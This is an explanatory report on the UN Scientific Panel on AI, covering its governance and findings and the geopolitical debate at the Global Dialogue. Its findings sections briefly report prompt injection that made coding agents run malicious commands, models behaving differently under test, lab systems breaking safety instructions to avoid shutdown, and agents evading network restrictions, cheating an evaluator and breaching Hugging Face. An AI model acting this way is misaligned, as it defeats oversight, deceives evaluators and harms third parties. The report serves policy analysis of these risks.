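The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the Panel's secretariat, with staff from ITU, UNESCO and other UN bodies. Three people from the United Nations University help with drafting and editing. They answer to the Panel on the content of its reports and to the university on administrative matters. This arrangement is meant to keep other UN officials from influencing the text. The UN does not review or approve the findings.

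According to Oweke, governments had wanted to limit the UN to administrative help because its agencies compete for money and for control over AI policy. The governments were unwilling to let the digital office run the secretariat alone. Tucker and colleagues want a firmer separation because the office that coordinates the secretariat has its own policy goals. The separate reporting line for drafters partly addresses this concern, but the office still handles the Panel's fundraising and press relations.

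The Panel needs donors because the Assembly gave it no new money. Its first report lists the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. The secretariat acknowledges that the Panel could not have done its work without them. The report does not give amounts, separate money from help in kind, or state any conditions.

### The Panel compared with two other scientific reviews

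The Panel most closely resembles the IPCC and the International AI Safety Report. The Safety Report began at the 2023 AI summit in the United Kingdom. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page, the government commissioned Bengio to chair it, and an interim version came out in May 2024, followed by the first full report in January 2025. A second full report came out in 2026.

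| | Scientific Panel | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the authors | The Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them | A bureau that governments elect, mainly from government nominations | The chair, whom the UK government commissioned |
| Do governments approve the text? | No | Yes, the summary for policymakers, line by line | No, but an international advisory panel comments |
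| Length of a cycle | One year, with briefs in between | Six to seven years | About one year |
| Scope | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Climate science, effects and possible responses | Capabilities and risks of advanced AI |
| Funding | Existing UN resources, governments and a private fund | Mainly voluntary government contributions | Mainly the UK government |

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the Safety Report's objectives and procedures three months before the interim version appeared, which gave the project an early advantage over the Panel. The document also committed the project to an open process, subject to government confidentiality.

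The IPCC has much more elaborate rules than the Panel. Its member governments meet in a plenary that sets the rules for handling conflicts of interest, preparing reports and making decisions. The Assembly created no such plenary for AI. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution, which left the Panel to invent its own methods while writing its first report.

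### What line-by-line approval buys and costs

IPCC scientists write long technical chapters and a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates then go through the summary line by line with the scientists until they agree on the wording. The scientists can refuse a change that the chapters don't support.

Approving the findings gives governments a sense of ownership. A government that has accepted a sentence about rising sea levels finds it hard to dismiss the same sentence later in treaty negotiations. Approval also forces officials to read the findings closely. The AI panel has no comparable approval process, so a government that dislikes one of its conclusions can say it never agreed to it.

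Government approval makes IPCC reports slower and less blunt. Any delegation can hold up a sentence, which favours wording that none of them objects to. Tucker and colleagues consider approval the IPCC's most serious independence problem, and Oweke reports that the process has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

A six-year review cycle like the IPCC's would be a serious handicap in AI. The Panel's first report cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that continued for six years, the length would double 10 to 18 times, growing more than a thousandfold. Even in one year, it would grow three to eight times. The trend may not last, but a review on the IPCC's timetable would describe systems that few people still used.

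IPCC reports take so long because they need government approval and go through several rounds of expert and government review, which catch mistakes. The AI panel saved time on both, so its first report was quick partly because it was checked less. More outside review would be worth a delay of a few weeks, but it probably wouldn't be worth waiting for 193 governments to agree on every sentence.

### The Oxford proposal for a council of states

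*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), from a group at Oxford, offered a compromise while governments were still negotiating. It responded to the first draft of the resolution, from March 2025, which had two tiers of individuals: an advisory committee of 40, elected by the General Assembly, and an expert committee of 20, appointed by the Secretary-General. The proposal replaced the advisory committee with a council of 40 member states, which would include the leading AI countries by custom.

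Under the council, a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current job in, or significant income from, government or industry would oversee the science. Four working groups would cover capabilities and risks, effects on society, access to AI, and sustainable development. Each group could include up to three people with industry ties and would publish a report, followed by an update six months later. The committee would combine the groups' work into an annual report.

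The council would approve the choice of experts and then the annual report. It would aim for consensus, but a two-thirds majority would be enough. Any state on the council could add a footnote recording its dissent. Changing the experts' text would also take two-thirds of the council, or 27 of the 40 states.

Morse and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, where a board of 35 states approves updates to safety standards. They expect governments to be more willing to publicise and use a report that those governments have approved.

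The footnotes are the best part of the plan because they would let a government state its objection without deleting a finding or delaying everyone else. The voting rule is riskier, since twenty-seven governments could overrule the experts on a scientific question and fourteen could block the whole report. A coalition of either size is easy to imagine on subjects such as state surveillance or the concentration of computing power.

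Countries were similarly divided in the negotiations. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the Panel and a larger one in nominating experts, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The final design is closer to the richer countries' position. When the Assembly adopted it, Iraq's representative, speaking for the developing countries, said they had shown "considerable flexibility", while Denmark's, speaking for the European Union, stressed scientific independence (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*).

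### Is the Panel worth having?

Critics can fairly ask why the world needs two annual reviews of AI research, both with Bengio in a leading role. The two overlap, and the Panel's first report repeatedly cites the Safety Report, including for the argument that governments may have to act before good evidence exists. The UN says the Panel provides continuing assessments, "unlike one-off reports", but the Safety Report is also annual.

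The difference in scope is a better answer. The Safety Report deals with the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, while the Panel also covers benefits, human rights and the needs of countries that mostly use systems built elsewhere. The Panel also has a mandate from the General Assembly and a fixed place on the agenda of the Global Dialogue. If it stopped work, governments would lose little information on frontier risks but considerably more on the other subjects. Governments should not treat agreement between the two reviews as independent confirmation.

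Tucker and colleagues suspect that the Panel has not used its wider scope well. They found that its first report emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk too much, and noted that this emphasis matched the research interests of some of the Panel's best-known members. The emphasis may still be justified, since a rare disaster can matter more than many common harms, but the Panel should explain how it ranked its topics.

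The panel's dependence on donors is a weakness, although the IPCC also relies mainly on voluntary contributions and has kept its scientific standing. The AI panel is more vulnerable because it has only four named donors, so losing one could disrupt its work. Tucker and colleagues propose pooling contributions so that no donor can tie its money to a particular report. This would reduce the influence of individual donors but would not guarantee enough money.

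Regional balance probably does little harm to the Panel's technical expertise. Some people worry that it does, because companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, yet the nationality rule limits the two countries to four members between them. But with 65 applicants for each seat, the UN did not have to choose between regional balance and competence, and reviewing research takes different skills from building models. Nationality is also a poor guide to experience. Tadesse, for example, is Ethiopian and works for Microsoft. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page describes backgrounds that range from core technical research to ethics, and the Panel can consult outside experts where it lacks expertise.

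The Panel's most serious limitation is its lack of access to company data. Climate scientists can measure ocean temperatures themselves, but much of the evidence about frontier models, such as unpublished test results and records of failures, belongs to the developers, and the Panel has no right to demand it. The Panel warned that safety tools often depend on limited test data that companies disclose, according to Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report*. Tucker and colleagues point out that the Panel then relied heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them for its claims about what AI can do.

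So far the UN has responded by inviting cooperation. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reported that, after the Hugging Face brief, Guterres encouraged experts from frontier laboratories and AI safety institutes to engage further with the Panel. The Oxford proposal included an industry council that would meet the experts at least three times a year, which might have made companies more willing to share information but would not have required it. Only authorities with legal power over the companies can compel disclosure. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models, including American ones, but the Panel has no right to see them. The United States, where OpenAI, Google and Microsoft are based, voted against the Panel's appointment.

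## What did the panel's first report find, and can it change policy?

The United Nations published the Scientific Panel's preliminary report in July 2026. It covers seven subjects, including the science of AI, jobs, security, human rights and child safety. According to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, the Co-Chairs described the report as a common baseline for all governments, including those of countries that don't develop AI.

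### What the Panel found

AI's abilities have grown quickly. On Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions that researchers designed to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, it rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%. AI still has trouble with factual accuracy, long projects, physical equipment and many languages. Rising scores also make AI harder to measure, because a test that every leading model passes can't show which is better.

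A few countries and companies control most AI development. The United States has 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China has 15% and the rest of the world has 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and all others 13. The American share is therefore smaller for models (55%) than for computing power. Companies produced 91% of notable models, so they make many of the decisions about safeguards and release.

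More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but adoption is much lower in poorer countries. AI works well in only a few of the world's more than 7,000 languages. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

Access to AI is not enough to bring benefits. In India, AI helped screen over 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease, and saved thousands from blindness because a care network was already in place to treat them. In Türkiye, researchers ran a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in mathematics practice than those without AI, but worse in a later test. A tutoring system that gave hints raised practice scores by 127% and reduced the harm to later test scores.

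The Panel treats AI agents as a new problem for governments. Agents can plan and act towards goals using software tools, but existing oversight mostly assumes that a person checks what the system produces. Agents also give attackers a new target. Attackers got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts by hiding instructions in documents or code that the agents read.

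The ability to find software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with help from advanced models, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. A criminal could use a similar model to look for the same flaws.

Developers also lack reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems. Some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it, so a good result doesn't prove that a model is safe. Bengio said in the press release that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

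### How strong the evidence is

The figures on computing power come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, in which Pilz and colleagues collected public information on 500 large clusters of AI chips. They estimated that their data covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, so unreported clusters could change the percentages. The Panel's main text refers to the largest "known" clusters, but its executive summary omits the word "known".

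The United States almost certainly leads. The Panel notes that the largest American cloud companies spend about three times as much on equipment as the rest of the world combined, which is consistent with the 75% figure. Both figures are poor measures of who benefits, because a company in Kenya can rent computers in Virginia.

The Panel reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. This finding rests on work by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. It estimated how long a task, measured by the time people need, each model can complete with a 50% success rate. The Panel's executive summary omits this success rate, which is too low for most unsupervised work. The tasks also have clear goals that a computer can score, unlike much of people's work. The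 trend is good evidence that AI is improving rapidly at software tasks, but a poor guide to when companies can safely leave such work to agents.

In July the evidence on control was weaker. The Panel wrote that AI systems in laboratories had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. For similar behaviour, its main text cites a 2024 survey of AI deception instead of the original experiments. The Panel doesn't report how often models behaved this way or how far the researchers had designed the situation to provoke it. Laboratory tests of this kind can show that a model is capable of resisting shutdown, but not how likely it is to do so in ordinary use.

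The report also contains mistakes. The Panel cites a 2017 study of One Laptop per Child, a programme that gave children computers, as evidence that well-designed AI tools have improved learning. The executive summary compares jobs in 2018 with jobs in 1945 without naming a country, while the main text gives the earlier year as 1940 and the country as the United States. Neither mistake affects a major finding, but a government that dislikes the report could use them to dismiss the rest of it. More outside review would probably have caught them.

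### Where the Panel reports disagreement

The Panel is most open about disagreement in its section on the economy. Cautious forecasts put AI's contribution to total factor productivity (how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital) at under 1% over ten years. Other forecasts have it raising gross domestic product by 5–7% over the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output grows about tenfold while real wages fall sharply. The Panel explains the disagreement with a large survey of forecasters, in which most of it remained even when everyone assumed the same pace of AI progress, because they differed on how labour markets would absorb AI.

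The Panel is less careful with the evidence on jobs. Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel treats this contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That may be true, but the Danish study covers a much broader group of workers, so part of the difference could be due to age.

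The report is more general about policy and the future. The Panel counted over 40 types of governance instrument, such as laws, technical standards and company commitments, and found that few include a way to measure whether they work. The report would therefore give a minister little help in choosing between them. The Panel's forecasts for the "short", "medium" and "long" term, which end with self-improving agents, have no dates or probabilities.

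The Panel lists several questions that it can't yet answer with confidence:

- whether productivity gains on individual tasks will add up to growth across the economy
- how AI will affect employment, especially for people starting their careers
- how much AI helps terrorists and other non-state actors with biological and chemical weapons
- how much energy, water and minerals AI uses over its whole life cycle
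- which governance instruments work

The Panel reports that AI is lowering the expertise people need to develop biological weapons, but that researchers poorly understand how much this raises the risk of a deliberate pandemic. Governments looking for risk limits that serve their shared interests would most need to know the size of that increase.

### The evidence dilemma

Many of these gaps will take years to close, and governments may have to act sooner. The Panel calls this the "evidence dilemma", an idea from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A government that acts early may impose a costly rule against a danger that turns out to be small. If it waits for good evidence, the harm may already have happened.

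Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safety rule costs 5 and would prevent a disaster costing 100, and that there is a 20% chance the danger is real. If a government adopts the rule now, it pays 5. If it waits, it pays for the rule only once evidence shows that the danger is real, but it loses 100 if the disaster comes first.

If a real danger has a 50% chance of causing the disaster before the evidence arrives, the expected loss from waiting is 0.2 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 5) = 10.5, which is more than the loss from acting now. If that chance is only 10%, the expected loss from waiting is 2.9, and waiting becomes the better choice.

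Faster evidence can therefore make waiting reasonable, which is a good argument for a body like the Panel. But nobody knows the real numbers for AI, and people who disagree about them will reach opposite conclusions from the same report.

Governments also have options between doing nothing and imposing a costly rule. They can require companies to report serious incidents, let outsiders test models, and monitor systems after release. These measures are fairly cheap and produce evidence needed for later decisions. The Panel discusses all three and considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable".

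The Panel's own timetable makes the problem worse. At its first meeting, in March, Guterres asked for a substantive assessment within "a few months" (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). The members had three months, and had to rely on research that was already ageing. They warned, for example, that newer systems had probably surpassed the results they cited on how well AI does AI research.

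Working faster would not have solved the problem. From May to July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The incidents began while the Panel was still writing its report, but OpenAI disclosed the breach only in July, so the Panel's members had no way to see the best real-world evidence for one of their main warnings.

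The Panel's thematic brief on the incident, still its only one at the end of September, explains why greater ability doesn't cure this kind of failure. A system that makes mistakes because it lacks knowledge usually improves as it becomes more capable, but one whose goal conflicts with what its users want can get better at pursuing that goal and hiding what it does.

In the brief, the Panel separates what happened from what might happen with more capable agents, and gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. The accompanying United Nations press release makes a stronger claim, that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", but it also describes the immediate lesson as a failure to follow basic cybersecurity practices. One incident shows that such a failure is possible, but researchers need reports from many companies to learn how common it is.

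The next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, and the questions may have changed by then. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reported that by November 2026 executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX were calling for slower AI development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta opposed this. A government that wants to know what a slowdown would prevent, and what would be lost, will need another brief or have to wait until May 2027.

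### When scientific reports influence governments

Researchers have studied this question for decades in environmental policy. *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), a book edited by Mitchell, Clark, Cash and Dickson, compares assessments of problems such as acid rain, climate change and ozone loss. Many had little direct effect. Those that did tended to have three qualities in the eyes of the people who might use them:

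- **Salience:** the report answers a question that they face, in time for their decision.
- **Credibility:** they believe that the facts and methods are sound.
- **Legitimacy:** they believe that the process was fair and took their interests and views into account.

Different audiences judge these qualities differently, and improving one can weaken another. Adding government representatives may make a report more legitimate to governments and less credible to scientists. Oweke similarly argues that bodies like the Panel lose authority when they fail to balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy.

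The Panel's first report is probably most useful to governments with few AI experts of their own. For them, a free research summary written by people from 37 countries is relevant and fairly easy to trust. However, the Panel's website offers the full report only in English and French, though the executive summary is available in all six official UN languages. The report is likely to have less influence on the US government, because it has more expertise than the Panel and opposed the Panel's appointment.

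McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, questions the Panel's claim to a "strictly scientific, non-political mandate". He argues that the Panel warns about a few companies' power while promoting the rapid spread of AI, which would make poorer countries more dependent on those companies. This is partly unfair, since the Panel also warns that countries relying on foreign models can lose practical control over them. But McNeil is right that deciding what counts as an opportunity is a political judgment. The Panel also writes that the global AI fund proposed by Guterres "may help". This is awkward for an independent panel, because Guterres nominated its members for the General Assembly to appoint.

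### How ozone science shaped a treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Over the next decade, scientific bodies published different estimates of the damage, and governments could choose the one that suited them.

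This changed when NASA, the World Meteorological Organization, the UN Environment Programme and other bodies brought together about 150 scientists for a joint assessment, published the following year as *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*. It gave negotiators one authoritative account of what CFCs were likely to do. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, under which industrialised countries would halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

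Governments agreed to these cuts before scientists had settled what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica, which British researchers had reported in 1985. In March 1988 an international panel concluded that CFCs were the main cause and that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere. Within weeks DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs.

The treaty also required governments to review its limits against new evidence at least every four years. Expert panels covered the science, the effects on health and the environment, and the technology. The technology experts included engineers from industry, who could tell governments which uses of CFCs had workable substitutes. In 1990 governments agreed to end the use of the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 industrialised countries brought the date forward to 1996.

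Science and commercial interests both contributed to this success. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and American producers wanted foreign competitors to face similar limits. Companies also expected to sell the substitutes. The assessments helped governments agree on how far and how fast to cut, but powerful countries and companies already had reasons to accept some limits.

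AI lacks several of the conditions that made those assessments so useful:

| | Ozone in the 1980s | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Scientists could measure the gases and the ozone layer themselves | Companies hold much of the evidence about leading models |
| What a limit could count | Tonnes of a few chemicals | Computing power, which is only a rough guide to danger |
| Pace of change | The chemicals stayed the same between assessments | Companies can release several new models between yearly reports |
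| Alternatives | Substitutes for most uses within a few years | No safer technology that offers the same benefits |
| Producers | A few large companies | A few large companies |

The last row is encouraging because a limit on frontier models would directly affect only a few companies. Of the conditions, governments could most easily change access to evidence, by requiring those companies to share test results and report incidents. Governments could also start with a modest limit and set a date to review it, as the treaty did, but four years between reviews would be much too long for AI.

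### Have governments used the report?

The best-documented uses of the report so far are by the UN's own leaders. When it came out, Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that on 24 November he told the Security Council that the Panel gives all countries the same evidence, and urged them to use it to agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to evaluate risks. His statements keep governments aware of the Panel's work, but they are weak evidence of its influence, because he proposed its members and wants it to succeed.

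The closest link to government action is the September call for mandatory testing of frontier models, which Finland and Norway led. It came out on the same day as the Panel's brief. According to enikos.gr's *AI*, a Greek article that draws on Politico, the call refers to the same Hugging Face incident as the brief. This doesn't show that the brief influenced the call, because the governments had probably agreed on the wording before the Panel published anything about the incident, and they could read about it in the companies' own disclosures.

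The Panel's brief and the call also overlap somewhat in substance. The brief notes that no single company or country sees enough AI incidents to identify every emerging pattern. The call asks governments to share reports of serious incidents, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). If governments set up a sharing system and cite the Panel's reasoning in its rules, that would be much better evidence of the Panel's influence than a speech. The system would also give the Panel some of the data it lacked in July.

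## Can the UN be a forum for rival visions of AI?

Governments could accept every finding in the Scientific Panel's report and still disagree about AI, because they want different things from it. They disagree most about who should supply AI to the rest of the world and who should set the rules. The Global Dialogue lets them discuss these questions but can't settle them.

### The United States: export AI, reject global control

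The US government wants other countries to build on American AI. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme under which groups of companies export chips, data storage, models, security and applications as a single package, and US agencies can help with the financing. The order's goal is worldwide adoption of American technology, standards and governance models, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Two weeks after the order, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios promoted American AI exports to Asian and Pacific ministers in South Korea (Kratsios, 2025, *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*).

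Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*.

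US officials don't want international bodies to write standards that Russia and China can influence, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Kratsios told the Council in September 2026 that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand", and that the UN should help countries share good practice instead of regulating, as The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reported. In 2025 he called existential risk, the idea that AI could threaten humanity's survival, an "ideological fixation".

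The worry about authoritarian influence is reasonable, since every government has a vote in the General Assembly whatever its human rights record. That worry justifies denying the UN power over AI, but not staying away from a meeting that has no such power. The US government seems to accept this distinction, since it sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to speak in Geneva. In June, a State Department official also saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov. Kratsios's remark about understanding partly supports the case for the Scientific Panel, whose job is to help governments understand the technology.

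American officials also promise partners "sovereign" AI, which the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) contrasts with global governance. A country would control its own AI systems but build them on American technology. This offer is weak because the US government can interrupt the supply. In 2026, it delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. According to participants in a Brookings discussion, many members of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, then wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models.

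### China: a central role for the UN, and a new organisation

China says the UN should be at the centre of AI governance. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported talks within the UN on creating an international institution for AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September 2026 that all countries should be free to choose their AI technology. He warned against an "us-vs.-them clique" and unnamed powers seeking "digital hegemony", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press story.

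Fu asked countries to promote open-source models, which are China's main practical offer to poorer countries. Participants in the Brookings discussion thought China had done more for other countries' AI capacity by releasing such models than through diplomatic commitments. No foreign government can switch off an open-weight model once a ministry has downloaded it, but the ministry still needs chips to run it and may have to wait or pay for the next version. The participants also noticed that Chinese companies, under commercial pressure, were starting to release models in stages.

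China is also building its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai a year later. They included no Western countries and few African ones. Some participants called the organisation an optics exercise without clear commitments.

A Chinese organisation with 29 signatories is hard to reconcile with a central role for the UN. China can argue, perhaps correctly, that the new body will add to the UN's work, but the signatories have so far shown little of what it will do. China also gives up very little by supporting the UN while the Dialogue makes no rules and leaves out military AI. The American preference for direct deals is just as self-interested, because the United States has the most to sell.

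### Europe, India and the developing countries

European governments are the most willing to accept international rules. In the EU's Geneva speech, published in EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), Roberto Viola welcomed the first UN meeting of all members on AI governance, stressed independent science and warned against a race to the bottom. However, the EU had just postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, which makes it a less confident model for others.

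Europeans do not always want the UN to write the rules either. British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Security Council that he wants a single set of global safety standards, but he plans to pursue them through the G20, which the United Kingdom will lead in 2027.

India aims for the widest possible agreement. When it hosted the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters he was trying to "maximize the number" of countries endorsing the declaration and hoped for more than 80, according to Common Dreams. This approach gives more countries a part in the result, but a declaration that so many governments can endorse within days is unlikely to require much of them.

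Developing countries mostly want the means to use and shape AI, but not all of them treat safety as secondary. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis G. Brown II, warned the UN in September against letting "today's hesitation" lead to catastrophe.

Many of these countries would prefer not to choose between Washington and Beijing. El Salvador joined Pax Silica in June 2026, and less than two weeks later its UN ambassador, Egriselda López, co-chaired the Dialogue in Geneva. A small country has good reason to do both, because it can get better terms while suppliers compete for it, and a universal forum gives it a say that a bilateral deal would not.

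### Two resolutions that passed without a vote

In 2024 the United States and China had appeared closer, each co-sponsoring an AI resolution led by the other in the General Assembly. The Assembly adopted both without a vote. Resolution 78/265, adopted on 21 March, was a US-led text on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, and had more than 120 co-sponsors. Resolution 78/311, adopted on 1 July, was a Chinese-led text on capacity-building, and had more than 140.

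Each text had passages that suited its main author. In the American text, governments called on one another not to use AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law, while in the Chinese text they called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment for AI. Chinese diplomats could read the latter as criticism of US limits on chip exports, but the United States could endorse the text without lifting those limits.

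The resolutions show that governments agreed on some broad aims, such as closing the gap between rich and poor countries, and that neither power objected enough to insist on a vote. They are not evidence of agreement on who should supply AI or write its rules. Both texts were non-binding, excluded military uses, and provided no money, so governments gave up little by supporting a rival's resolution.

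The cooperation also depended on who was in power in Washington. The Biden administration sponsored the American text and endorsed the Chinese one. Less than two years later, the Trump administration voted against appointing the Scientific Panel's members.

The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" has lasted longer. It also appears in the Chinese-led resolution and became the title of one of the Dialogue's four themes in Geneva. Shared wording saves negotiators from arguing again about what to call the subject, though it doesn't settle their disputes.

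### What the AI companies told the Security Council

Companies, like countries, have competing visions of AI. On 23 September 2026, France convened a Security Council meeting on AI, where the heads of three AI companies spoke.

Sam Altman of OpenAI said that no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on everyone else, according to Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council* (2026). He also asked for international standards, fast incident reporting and secure channels for companies and governments to share safety incidents, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

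Dario Amodei of Anthropic called AI the most important security issue in the world. He wanted common standards for testing models and narrow agreements, such as one against AI-built biological weapons.

Clément Delangue of Hugging Face argued for open-source AI. Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents attacked his company, it defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions. Delangue expects more attacks to come from closed systems and more defences to rely on open ones.

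Each man recommended something that would suit his company. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading models closed and already test them, so common standards would probably burden them less than smaller competitors. Hugging Face distributes open models. These interests don't make any of the men wrong. Delangue's story is evidence that restrictions can hinder defenders, but it is one case, and fewer restrictions also help attackers.

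Yoshua Bengio, Co-Chair of the Scientific Panel, spoke fourth. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he urged governments to reject the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race. He called the race "the product of choices" made by the companies themselves. He added that the companies had said they would slow down if they could, and that they can.

Altman denied making the claim about OpenAI. He told the Council that his company was not in a race that would prevent it from slowing down, and that it had slowed down on its own before. Amodei also promised to slow down as much as safety required. But ABC News noted that both companies had released new models in the week or so after their leaders called for the industry to "pace the frontier".

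Bengio is right that a company can delay a model, but one that can pause for two weeks may not be able to pause for two years while competitors take its customers. Martin argues in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Bengio seems to agree about the incentives, since he told the Council not to count on the companies. He wants governments to license frontier AI, require liability insurance and make developers show independent experts that a system is safe. Whether companies can choose to slow down therefore matters less than whether the United States and China would both impose such rules, and the US government has said it won't accept global ones.

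His speech also creates a problem for the Panel, which is not allowed to recommend policies. Bengio is free to give his own views, but licensing is a policy, and governments that already distrust the Panel might not separate its Co-Chair's views from its findings.

### How the Geneva meeting worked

The Dialogue opened formally at the General Assembly in September 2025. Consultations began in January 2026, some by region, some by theme and some online. Organisations and individuals sent more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, and most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026).

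The two groups differ because most governments represent countries that use AI built elsewhere, while many of the researchers and campaigners who follow AI governance do so out of concern about harm. The ranking reflects only the views of the people and governments who chose to write in. The two priorities overlap, because a regulator without engineers can't check a company's safety claims, but they compete for time at a two-day meeting and for money afterwards.

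The UN slightly overstates the agreement among the submissions. *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a UN release carried by EIN Presswire, describes a consensus that the process should continue, citing more than 500 submissions that asked for this, about a third of the total. The others may have agreed or not mentioned it.

Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups then met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The four main sessions covered AI's opportunities and effects, the divide between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight. The Panel presented its report, and delegations gave prepared statements. Strickland talked about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The G20 Interfaith Forum's notes on the second day (2026) record her saying that AI would bring significant benefits if adoption was widespread and responsible.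 Guterres proposed a pledge on child safety and asked that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030.

Sources disagree about attendance. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. Brookings says all 193 member states took part.

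The figure of 163 is the best measure of government attendance because it counts delegations and comes from coverage of the Co-Chairs' summary. All 193 states had a right to attend. The EU's larger figure may include countries that sent experts or campaigners but no delegation.

If all 163 delegations in Geneva came from UN member states, 30 members were absent, so at least 88 of the 118 countries outside the Advisory Body's seven sampled initiatives attended.

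### The Co-Chairs' summary

López and her Co-Chair, Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence":

- AI could do a lot for development, but countries must weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still decide who benefits, so countries need sustained investment and cooperation.
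- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place to meet.

Most groups outside government had put safety first, yet none of the four points mentions testing frontier models or keeping control of AI agents. The closest point to these is the protection of children. The list matches the governments' ranking more closely than any other group's, which is not surprising because governments lead the process. The Hugging Face attack might have changed the discussion, but it became public only after the delegates had left Geneva.

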